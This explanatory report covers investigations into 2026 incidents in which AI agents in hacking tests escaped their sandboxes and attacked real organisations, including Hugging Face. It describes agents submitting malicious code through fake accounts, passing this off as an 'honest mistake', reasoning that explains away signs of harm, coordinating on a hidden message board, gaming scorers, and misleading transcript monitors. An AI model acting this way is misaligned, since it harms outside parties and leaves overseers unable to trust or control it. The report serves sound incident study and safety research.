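*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) reports that how faithfully a model's written reasoning reflects its actual reasons depends on the placement and form of such cues. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites an experiment by Algaba and colleagues on whether reading a model's reasoning helps another reader predict if the model's answer is correct. The benefit changed substantially with how capable the reader was and whether it could also see the prompt. An investigator should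 therefore get the prompt along with the reasoning, and should be wary of a verdict from a weak automated reader.

The most capable models also seem to need written reasoning less. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) states that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". The model could also complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic found a similar change in Claude Mythos 5.2. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

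Outsiders may not see a system's reasoning at all. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that OpenAI's reasoning models give customers only a summary. An investigator who has only a summary doesn't know what it left out. Anthropic has a setting that returns the full text.

### How Anthropic changed its diagnosis

In 2026, Claude models doing hacking exercises broke into the real systems of several outside organisations, because a misconfiguration had left a supposedly sealed test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's first explanation relied heavily on the models' own reasoning, and the company withdrew part of it less than two months later.

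Anthropic began searching its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, and found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that the company had reviewed 141,006 test runs. Anthropic used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, but the agent missed some in which the models also had internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. Among the missed transcripts they found a fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September.

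The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 percent, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. A possible weakness is that the reviewing model might accept another Claude model's reasoning that an intrusion was harmless. Finding the four known incidents again is some reassurance, but nobody can measure how well a search detects unknown incidents.

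In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the scaffold and test environment around a model, and an alignment failure is one in which the model itself acts against its developer's intentions.) Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, and their reasoning often described the real systems they reached as part of the exercise. The company accepted this account and wrote that the models "believed" it. It added that the lengths Claude Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed.

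By 31 August the diagnosis had begun to change. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still blamed poor operational security, but also named two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In the September assessment, Anthropic called the first "biased reasoning", meaning that the model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify its actions, and the second "recklessness", meaning that it continues with a task even when doing so could cause harm. Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

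The four models described their situations differently.

| Model | What its reasoning said about the real systems | Anthropic's September view |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | They were part of a simulated internet | It ignored strong evidence that they were real; the most worrying case |
| Internal research model | They were part of a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company | It investigated the question but misread the evidence; it stopped attacking the company it recognised |
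| Claude Opus 4.7 | They belonged to a real company that was part of the exercise | It did not check whether it had permission |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | They were part of the exercise | Less worrying, partly because it tried eight times to give up the task; not yet studied in the same depth |

### What the follow-up tests found

In its most direct test, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the transcript separately. The copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in its reasoning for about 1 percent of actions. At one point it wrote that a website's bot defences smelled "like the REAL internet", but one action later it concluded that the internet was probably simulated. For the internal research model, the corresponding figures were 66 and 31 percent while it was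 investigating whether the internet was real.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the models, because the fresh copies did not have the earlier context. That context included the false assurance that there was no internet access, and anyone who had received it would reasonably need more evidence to believe otherwise. But this would not explain why Mythos 5 acknowledged the danger less often as the evidence accumulated.

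Investigators interrupted the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it chose its plan, the model acknowledged in up to 88 percent of its answers that they might. By action 250 of 1,881, the share had fallen to about 15 percent. It dropped to almost zero after the software condensed the transcript to save space, then rose to about 40 percent after the software condensed it again.

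The model's answers also depended on who it expected to read them. When the question described the answer as a private note that operators would not read, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27 percent of answers, compared with 13 percent otherwise. When it admitted some risk and investigators asked why it was carrying on, in 56 percent of cases it went back to insisting that there was no risk. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7 percent. Anthropic concluded that some of these contradictory answers could not be honest reports of what the model believed, but found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading. Reruns with edited evidence gave further reason for doubt, because clearer signs that the situation was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote much more than what it did.

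Opus 4.7's reasoning described the target accurately but gave a poor account of the model's conduct. When investigators asked, the model called the company real in 89 percent of answers and claimed to have permission in 75 percent. But when they asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model always conceded that the permission did not cover them. A model might answer this way because it had concealed a guilty belief or because it had never considered whether it had permission. Anthropic's evidence favours the second explanation, since the model hardly ever mentioned permission in its reasoning.

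Follow-up questions can also lead a model to the answer they suggest. The internal research model at least partly admitted bias in every answer, but it was responding to a question that accused it of explaining away unwelcome evidence. Anthropic found that "What's going on?" often got a different reply than a pointed question about the internet did. The company also used language models to classify most of the text and could not check every result by hand, so it has more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

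Mythos 5's reasoning could mislead software as well as people. Anthropic tested an automated monitor that reads transcripts after the event, and it flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions. With the reasoning text removed, it flagged about 50 percent. By contrast, the internal research model's reasoning helped the monitor, which would probably have missed that incident if the model had not written about the harm it caused. An investigator could therefore read each transcript first without the reasoning and then with it, and look closely at any action that seems harmless only on the second reading.

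The September diagnosis did not clear the people who set up the tests of responsibility, because Anthropic still believed that the intrusions would not have happened if the environment had been sealed off as intended. Anthropic also failed to find a single root cause in its training data for the biased reasoning.

### Reading the model's activations

Activations are the numbers that a neural network computes internally as it processes text. They are separate from the model's written reasoning, so they could reveal a doubt that the reasoning leaves out, but they are hard to interpret.

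Anthropic mainly used natural language autoencoders, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced in May. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so a useful description has to carry information about the activation. But training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable. In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the method to find cases in which the model appeared to recognise a test without mentioning it, and they confirmed these case studies with other techniques.

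Anthropic applied the method to 234 actions by Mythos 5 in which the reasoning called the environment simulated. In 44 of them (19 percent), the description indicated that something was real, although the surrounding text did not suggest this. A second tool measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word. It found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 percent of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2 percent in similar control sentences.

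These effects are small, and the descriptions can be ambiguous or contain invented details. Phrases such as "building a justification for continuing" appeared repeatedly in the descriptions for 4 percent of Mythos 5's reassuring answers to follow-up questions. These phrases might reveal a hidden motive, or they might just describe the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing. The evidence is a little stronger for the internal research model. The same signal appeared in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target but carried on anyway, and never reliably in answers where it accepted that the targets were real and stopped.

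Anthropic called the activation evidence weak and did not treat it as decisive, though it gave a reading more weight when both tools supported the same conclusion. It trusted the reasoning text and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That is a sensible reason to be cautious about new tools, but it doesn't ensure that the text and answers accurately report the system's reasons.

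Simpler methods may work better for narrow questions. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one thing in a model's activations, such as whether it is about to use a hint. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin report that probes predicted the use of hints before the model had written any reasoning. These early probes were as accurate as a language model that read all of the reasoning, and probes applied after the reasoning were more accurate. But someone has to know what to look for and have examples to train the probe on.

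Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, now puts more effort into incident inquiries. Lindsey explains that these inquiries often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely, which has proved difficult, and towards tools that can improve safety within 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier. By December 2026, Anthropic had based some of its working monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but the team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

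## What can be learned by running the system again?

Investigators can come close to replaying an incident with an AI agent, which they can't do with a pilot or a nurse. They can restart the agent from a saved point, let it act a hundred times, change something it was told, and count how often the harm recurs. These tests don't rely on the model's own account of its reasons, so they are a useful check on the kind of reasoning text that misled Anthropic in July 2026.

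### Four ways to rerun a system

What investigators can rerun depends on what somebody preserved. In the table, weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a random seed is a number that fixes the software's random choices.

| Method | What investigators do | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | Repeat one run with every input unchanged | Weights, full prompts, settings, random seed, recorded tool replies, and the same software and hardware for running the model |
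| Resampling | Cut a transcript at a chosen point and let the model continue many times | Weights, settings, the word-for-word transcript up to that point, and working or simulated tools |
| Re-enactment | Rebuild the setting and run the task from the start | The model version, scaffold and instructions, and a record of what the tools, files and permissions were like |
| Ablation | Change one element in any of these reruns and compare the rates | The same material, plus unchanged runs for comparison |

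An exact replay mainly checks the evidence. If the invented hospital's triage model again returns a 4 for the stored input, investigators have good reason to think they have the right version of the model and a complete input. But a replay reproduces a single run, so it can't show whether the result was typical.

Resampling, or rerunning the system many times from the same point, can show how likely a decision was. In Anthropic's incidents, the internal research model stopped attacking a company that it recognised as real. When Anthropic restarted the model from that point and let it take up to ten actions, it backed off in only 5.5 percent of reruns, so the original stop is weak evidence of a reliable safeguard. The chance of stopping might be higher over a longer run. If each stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions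 about 43 percent of the time. If its decisions are strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

The same model's earlier mistake was more typical. When Anthropic replayed the stretch in which the model had tried to work out whether the internet was real, the model wrongly concluded 75 percent of the time that it was in a simulation.

Re-enactment is useful when the original setting no longer exists or is too dangerous to use again. For example, it would be irresponsible to release the same agent onto the real internet, where it might attack someone. A second language model usually simulates the websites, tools and people. Re-enactment also avoids a weakness of resampling, which starts after the model has begun to misbehave, so some of the later misbehaviour may be a continuation of what came before.

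### Why the same input can give a different output

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Investigators can fix the random seed or set the software to always pick the most likely token. Even then, many services give different answers to the same prompt.

The remaining variation comes from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits but do billions of such sums, and the order can depend on how many other customers' requests the server is handling.

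Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They asked a model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the server's load, all 1,000 answers matched. The fix slowed the model, and it helps an incident inquiry only if the provider was already using it when the harm occurred.

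It is harmless if a rerun gives a different name for the same birthplace, but in an agent's run of 1,800 actions, a small difference near the start could send the agent to another website or another plan. The agent's tools also add variation, because web pages change and files move. Exact replay is therefore often unrealistic for agents, and investigators have to work with how often a behavior occurs across repeated runs.

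### Ten runs out of 122

The best-documented example comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which in July 2026 was testing models on "capture the flag" exercises, in which an agent must retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, as was its standard practice at the time, and the models ran without the anti-hacking safeguards in Anthropic's general-release models.

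Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes the institute's finding that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people or organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, and that the tests covered seven models, with 43 runs for Mythos 5 and 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nine of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions used Mythos 5, so the tenth used GPT-5.6 Sol.

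In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then targeted a software project it had found online, whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise. It submitted a malicious change to the project's code and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. When an outside developer warned that the change was malicious, the model called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it and tried again. The maintainer never approved the change, and the run ended when the model reached its token limit. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

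Some of the exercises were faulty because their instructions prohibited using a network that the intended solution required. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs where it received these instructions. These ten runs are counted separately from the ten above. No one was watching live. "You just don't test without monitoring," Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American in *AI agents went rogue again*. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn called the experiment good science, but agreed that it should have been monitored from the start.

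### What nine cases in 43 can show

Nine cases in 43 runs is a rate of 21 percent, but another 43 runs would probably give a different number. A standard way to express the uncertainty is Wilson's 95 percent interval. For an observed rate p in n runs, with z = 1.96, its limits are:

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )

For 9 in 43, this gives about 11 to 35 percent, and for GPT-5.6 Sol's one in 35, roughly 0.5 to 15 percent. The other five models had 44 runs in total, about nine each, and none acted outside its limits. This is weak evidence that they rarely would, because a model that acted outside its limits a quarter of the time would still have about a 7 percent chance of not doing so in nine runs.

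Rare behaviour needs far more runs. If a behaviour occurs at rate r, the chance of missing it in n runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, investigators need:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r)

A 1 percent rate requires 299 runs, and a rate of one in a thousand requires 2,995. By the same formula, 300 runs without a case suggest a rate below about 1 percent, which could still mean thousands of incidents for an agent that handles a million tasks.

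These formulas assume independent runs. A hundred reruns from one point in one transcript share the same history, so they give a good estimate for that point but a poor one for the model in general. Investigators also learn less from running one scenario five times than from running five scenarios once each.

### Asking the model and watching it act

AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation on 23 October. They shared transcripts and discussed their findings, but ran separate experiments. In AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the worst run from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code.

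The researchers edited the summary that the software makes when it condenses a long transcript. In every experiment, they replaced misleading words, such as "personas" for real people, with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the model had found the maintainer only through a coincidental keyword match and that the attack would have consequences for real people. The model could continue for up to 50 turns, with simulated replies from its tools. In separate runs, the researchers asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, for a total of 225 runs per model.

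With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet even with all 16 clarifications, it went on to prepare or attempt an attack in all 25 runs. The researchers then added a section telling the model not to attack these people and to undo what it had already done. It still attacked in three of 25 runs (12 percent, with an interval of about 4 to 30 percent). In practice, such an instruction would often be in the system prompt or a user's message, where a model might follow it more reliably.

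Mythos 5 was the most extreme case, but six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The gap between what the models said and what they did depends partly on how the question was worded. When they were asked just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 clearly showed this gap.

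A direct question may bring the harm to the model's attention. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people in 11 to 57 percent of the runs that ended in an attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training in good conduct may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they lacked the information about Mythos 5's training needed to test this. A sensible answer in an interview is therefore poor evidence of what a model will do during a task.

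Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90 percent of its answers it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files in their projects. In 12 percent it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a fake environment, although 2026 was the correct year. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found favored a simulation, which would have made the attack acceptable. The model also became more confident that the maintainer was simulated as it went on. A language model that reviewed the tool results found that they were evidence against this view in 18 of 25 runs and supported it in one.

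### Which changes stopped the models

Anthropic had already run ablations on its own three incidents for its September assessment. Each ablation changed one thing, so the results are better evidence about causes than those from AISI's 16 edits, which were applied on top of one another.

| Starting point | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to its harmful plan | Signs that the internet was real | Wrote that it might be real in about 88% of reruns instead of 11%, but acted outside its sandbox in about 45% either way |
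| Mythos 5, same incident | A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | Never continued by the original route; looked for a simulated alternative in 22% |
| Opus 4.7, after finding a real company | A record showing a long-established business | Acted against the company in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7, same point | A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23%, almost all of it only reading |
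| Opus 4.7, same point | A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |
| Internal research model, after recognising a real company | A fictional name in place of the real one | Backed off in 0%, compared with 5.5% before |
| Internal research model, same point | An opening line in its reasoning that the environment was real | Backed off in 100% |

The results from both organisations are fairly consistent. Hints that a target was real did little to stop Mythos 5 or Opus 4.7, but a plain statement or prohibition usually stopped them. A designer could therefore use the scaffold to tell the model which systems are in scope.

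The timing of the scaffold's scope statement also matters. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90 percent of reruns when the reminder was the last item in its context, 55 percent when one of its own turns came in between, and 40 percent after three turns. Without a reminder, it never stopped. XenoSpectrum's summary of the October findings on the AISI incident describes a similar pattern, in which recognising harm early reduced attacks, but attacks almost never stopped once they had begun.

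In another change, Anthropic told the internal research model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In runs starting from the point where its original target disappeared, the model took this option every time within four turns. One contributing factor was that the model could neither finish nor abandon the exercise, which an investigator reading only its reasoning might easily have missed.

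### How newer models behaved

Both organisations then built simulated scenarios to test a wider range of models. Anthropic built an exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted limits. The exercise combined features of Anthropic's own incidents and AISI's, so the often-quoted figure of 82 percent for Mythos 5 does not come from a rerun of the model's worst incident. AISI generated 100 scenarios, each starting from a summary of failed attempts.

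| Model | Anthropic: at least one severely harmful action | Järviniemi and colleagues: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 0% |

Anthropic reports 150 runs. If each model had that many, the interval for Mythos 5 is about 75 to 87 percent. AISI used between 200 and 500 runs per model. Mythos 5 was the worst Claude model in both tests, but the results differ sharply on how much better its successors are. This is partly because Anthropic counted creating a fake identity, while AISI's figure covers only the last stage of an attack. In AISI's scenarios, Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27 percent of runs but tried to deliver malicious code in 8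 percent. Anthropic also warns that its simulator tries to draw out bad behaviour, so its rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce.

A model can have a low attack rate because it was unable to complete an attack. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did not complete one, they mostly cited practical obstacles in their reasoning, while the newer Claude models mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's rate of zero may therefore reflect limited ability, and OpenAI's later models did attack more often. Opus 4.8 also ran out of room in 153 of its 200 runs, so its rate might have been higher in a longer test.

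### Better training, or better at spotting tests?

XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the newer Claude models' restraint, but AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised that they were being evaluated.

A model that thinks the people and websites in a simulated test are fake may behave worse than it would in reality. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of AISI's runs that its tool results were fabricated, which makes its 32 percent result hard to interpret. But the models in the real incidents also wrote, wrongly, that their targets were simulated or at least part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model has noticed the simulation.

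A model that thinks it is being tested may behave better than usual. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2 percent of its runs, but when the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, 45 percent of its answers said it was an alignment test. The newer Claude models, which behaved best, were also much more likely to suspect a test on both measures.

Anthropic's best evidence about the effect of training comes from a controlled comparison. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and another version without them. It released the version without them because employees found it much more usable and its alignment scores were only slightly worse. Later, the company resumed training from a copy saved midway through Mythos 5's training, this time with a broader set of exercises. On a scale from 1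 to 10, with higher scores for more biased reasoning, the midway copy averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the version trained on the broader set about 2.8. Anthropic now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake.

This comparison is more persuasive than one between models trained months apart because both versions started from the same copy. But it used only 12 simulated scenarios and scored the model's reasoning, not its attacks. The extra exercises may also have made the model better at recognising a test.

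Transcripts of real incidents contain fewer signs of a simulation. Anthropic restarted three of them just before a harmful step, replacing the original model with a newer one. Mythos 5.1 avoided the harmful step on the next turn in roughly 75 to 85 percent of reruns of each transcript. Opus 5 always avoided it in Mythos 5's transcript, almost never in the internal research model's, and about half the time in Opus 4.7's. These results suggest that Mythos 5.1 has improved, but leave it unclear whether Opus 5 has. The reruns also tested only one turn, which followed another model's actions.

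A more decisive experiment would run the versions with and without the extra exercises through AISI's scenarios and measure how often each suspects a test. If the version with the extra exercises attacks less without being more suspicious, the training explains the difference. Researchers could also keep the model the same and reduce its suspicion, either with more realistic simulations, which AISI is working on, or by suppressing the internal activity associated with it. Anthropic tried suppression on an earlier model, and its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that misbehaviour rose in some tests. Comparing runs in which a model voices suspicion with those in which it doesn't is easier but gives weaker evidence, since a model can suspect a test without writing so.

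Records of real use would be the most direct evidence, but gathering enough of them would take time. If Mythos 5.1's true rate in comparable situations were the 0.3 percent that AISI measured, investigators would need records of about 1,000 such situations for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case.

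## Who investigates, and what access do they need?

An investigator can rerun a model or read its transcripts only if someone provides access, usually the company whose system caused the harm. The company can investigate the incident itself, hire a firm or invite outsiders. If a public body has the legal power to demand the evidence, the company may have to hand it over.

A company that investigates itself can start immediately and knows the system best. It can examine training data and source code that it would never show outsiders. But it decides where to look, and nobody else checks for what it missed. Anthropic noticed the fourth of its 2026 intrusions only because its staff were collecting transcripts for METR, a non-profit evaluator.

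Hiring an outside firm adds skills and a second opinion, but the client still sets the task and usually decides who sees the results. After its agents attacked another company in July 2026, OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings. OpenAI describes CrowdStrike as one of several experts "retained to assist counsel". Companies often hire investigators through their lawyers, partly in the hope that legal privilege will keep the work out of court, but it doesn't always do so. In 2020 a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, even though the bank's lawyers had commissioned it. Some companies publish such reports voluntarily, as the robotaxi developer Cruise did after a crash in 2023.

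Invited outsiders can reach and publish their own conclusions, within the terms they negotiate. They can't compel anyone to answer questions, and the company can decline to invite them again.

### How the NTSB investigates

The NTSB, which investigated the Tempe crash, can investigate without being invited. It can subpoena documents and witnesses, enter premises, and take and test wreckage. It can't make safety rules or fine anyone, which leaves it free to criticise the agencies that can, as it did with NHTSA after Tempe.

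The board still relies on the companies it investigates, because it can't employ an expert on every aircraft and car. Under its party system, it invites organisations to take part if their staff or products were involved and they can offer technical help, such as the airline, the engine maker and the pilots' union. Their specialists join working groups that a board investigator leads. They help gather the facts and may propose findings, but the board's staff write the analysis and its members vote on the probable cause.

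Parties also agree not to release information about the investigation without permission. In 2018 the board removed Tesla from its inquiry into a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, because the company had publicly given its own account. Tesla said it had already withdrawn.

A manufacturer that helps investigate its own product has a conflict of interest. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, raised this problem in a study the board commissioned in the late 1990s, and recommended that the board draw more on outside experts such as university engineers. The board's separation from blame and lawsuits gives a company's engineers less to lose by being candid, which reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it.

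The board's authority covers transport, so it could investigate Uber's car but not OpenAI's agents. The main public accounts of the July 2026 incident came from the two companies involved and from researchers OpenAI invited.

### Missed signals at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later reconstructed the following sequence.

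| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a message for other agents on an internal software service. Others soon use the service as a message board. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service. Around this time, an internal team notices an agent using the message board and forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to ExploitGym and the message board, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
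| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity crashes the service. Responders find signs of a takeover at administrator level and shut the service down. |
| 7–8 July | Hacking tests resume with a rebuilt service. Agents get back onto the internet and set up a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unknown attacker. OpenAI contacts it as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected. |
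| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems. |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack, informs the company and announces the incident publicly. |

The two companies made the connection by comparing evidence. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside platform, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to an intrusion into its own systems.

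OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered a faster response. The 27 June alert is the most striking because responders had already found both the test and the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not see the significance of the messages in early July. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to do things that look like hacking, which may explain why the on-call staff weren't alarmed. To judge their decision fairly, a reader would need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

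### Two reports on the same day

On 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report, and METR published a separate investigation it had conducted with Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. The reports are 37 and 91 pages long, respectively (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

OpenAI covered the longer period and had access to the training runs. Its researchers found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during training that contributed to the main model. Training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour. They also found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, which is good evidence that impossible tasks contributed to the incident.

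Outsiders can't check most of this. OpenAI also states that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but assessing this remedy was outside the terms it had agreed with METR. Forlini notes that OpenAI's account included neither the prompt it had given the agents nor any code, whereas Hugging Face's account, published in July, contained code and evidence from its systems.

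METR mainly investigated how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5 percent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. A search found no agents that tried to warn a human, though between three and six briefly considered it.

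The two reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers themselves. But the agents expected the scoring software to check how they had obtained each answer, and they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never switched on such a check. The agents' motive affects the remedy, since hiding the answers more securely would do little to deter an agent that already has them.

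### Six days on site

Wijk and Cotra work for METR. Greenblatt works for Redwood Research and joined them under contract. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI planned for them to spend two days at its offices, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days between 29 July and 16 August.

OpenAI set the period to be investigated as 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later. The agreement listed seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether ExploitGym had contributed. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded the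 agents' later takeover of some of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

The researchers had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request each set of data. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and eventually received a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the full reasoning text. The transcripts didn't include times for individual actions, so the team reconstructed those times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In tests, the typical error was about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours.

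To check whether OpenAI had given them enough transcripts, the team picked random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. On the second visit they had about 285 transcripts. Their sample included 15 messages about the attack, and they could find who had written only three of them. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale and estimated that those transcripts held roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity. With the final set, the team traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action and identified a likely author for six more. Outside investigators who receive records selected by a company could use a similar test if a second source, like the message board here, refers to the same events.

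Nobody could have read all of this material in six days. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and even at one million each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years. The team therefore relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

Sol made mistakes that the researchers took some time to notice, such as leaving out a large amount of data when preparing a chart. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent-looking description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy of Sol suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the action. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but they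 were not confident they would have detected it. They also ran out of time and left much of Sol's analysis unread, including most of its final search for agents evading security checks.

The team could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI stated that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model and preserve the evidence, but it ruled out the kind of reruns that had been very informative in the Anthropic and AISI inquiries. The team could read what the model had written but could not test what would have stopped it.

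OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the team's private report, and removed details of how the main model was trained and used. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions they point out.

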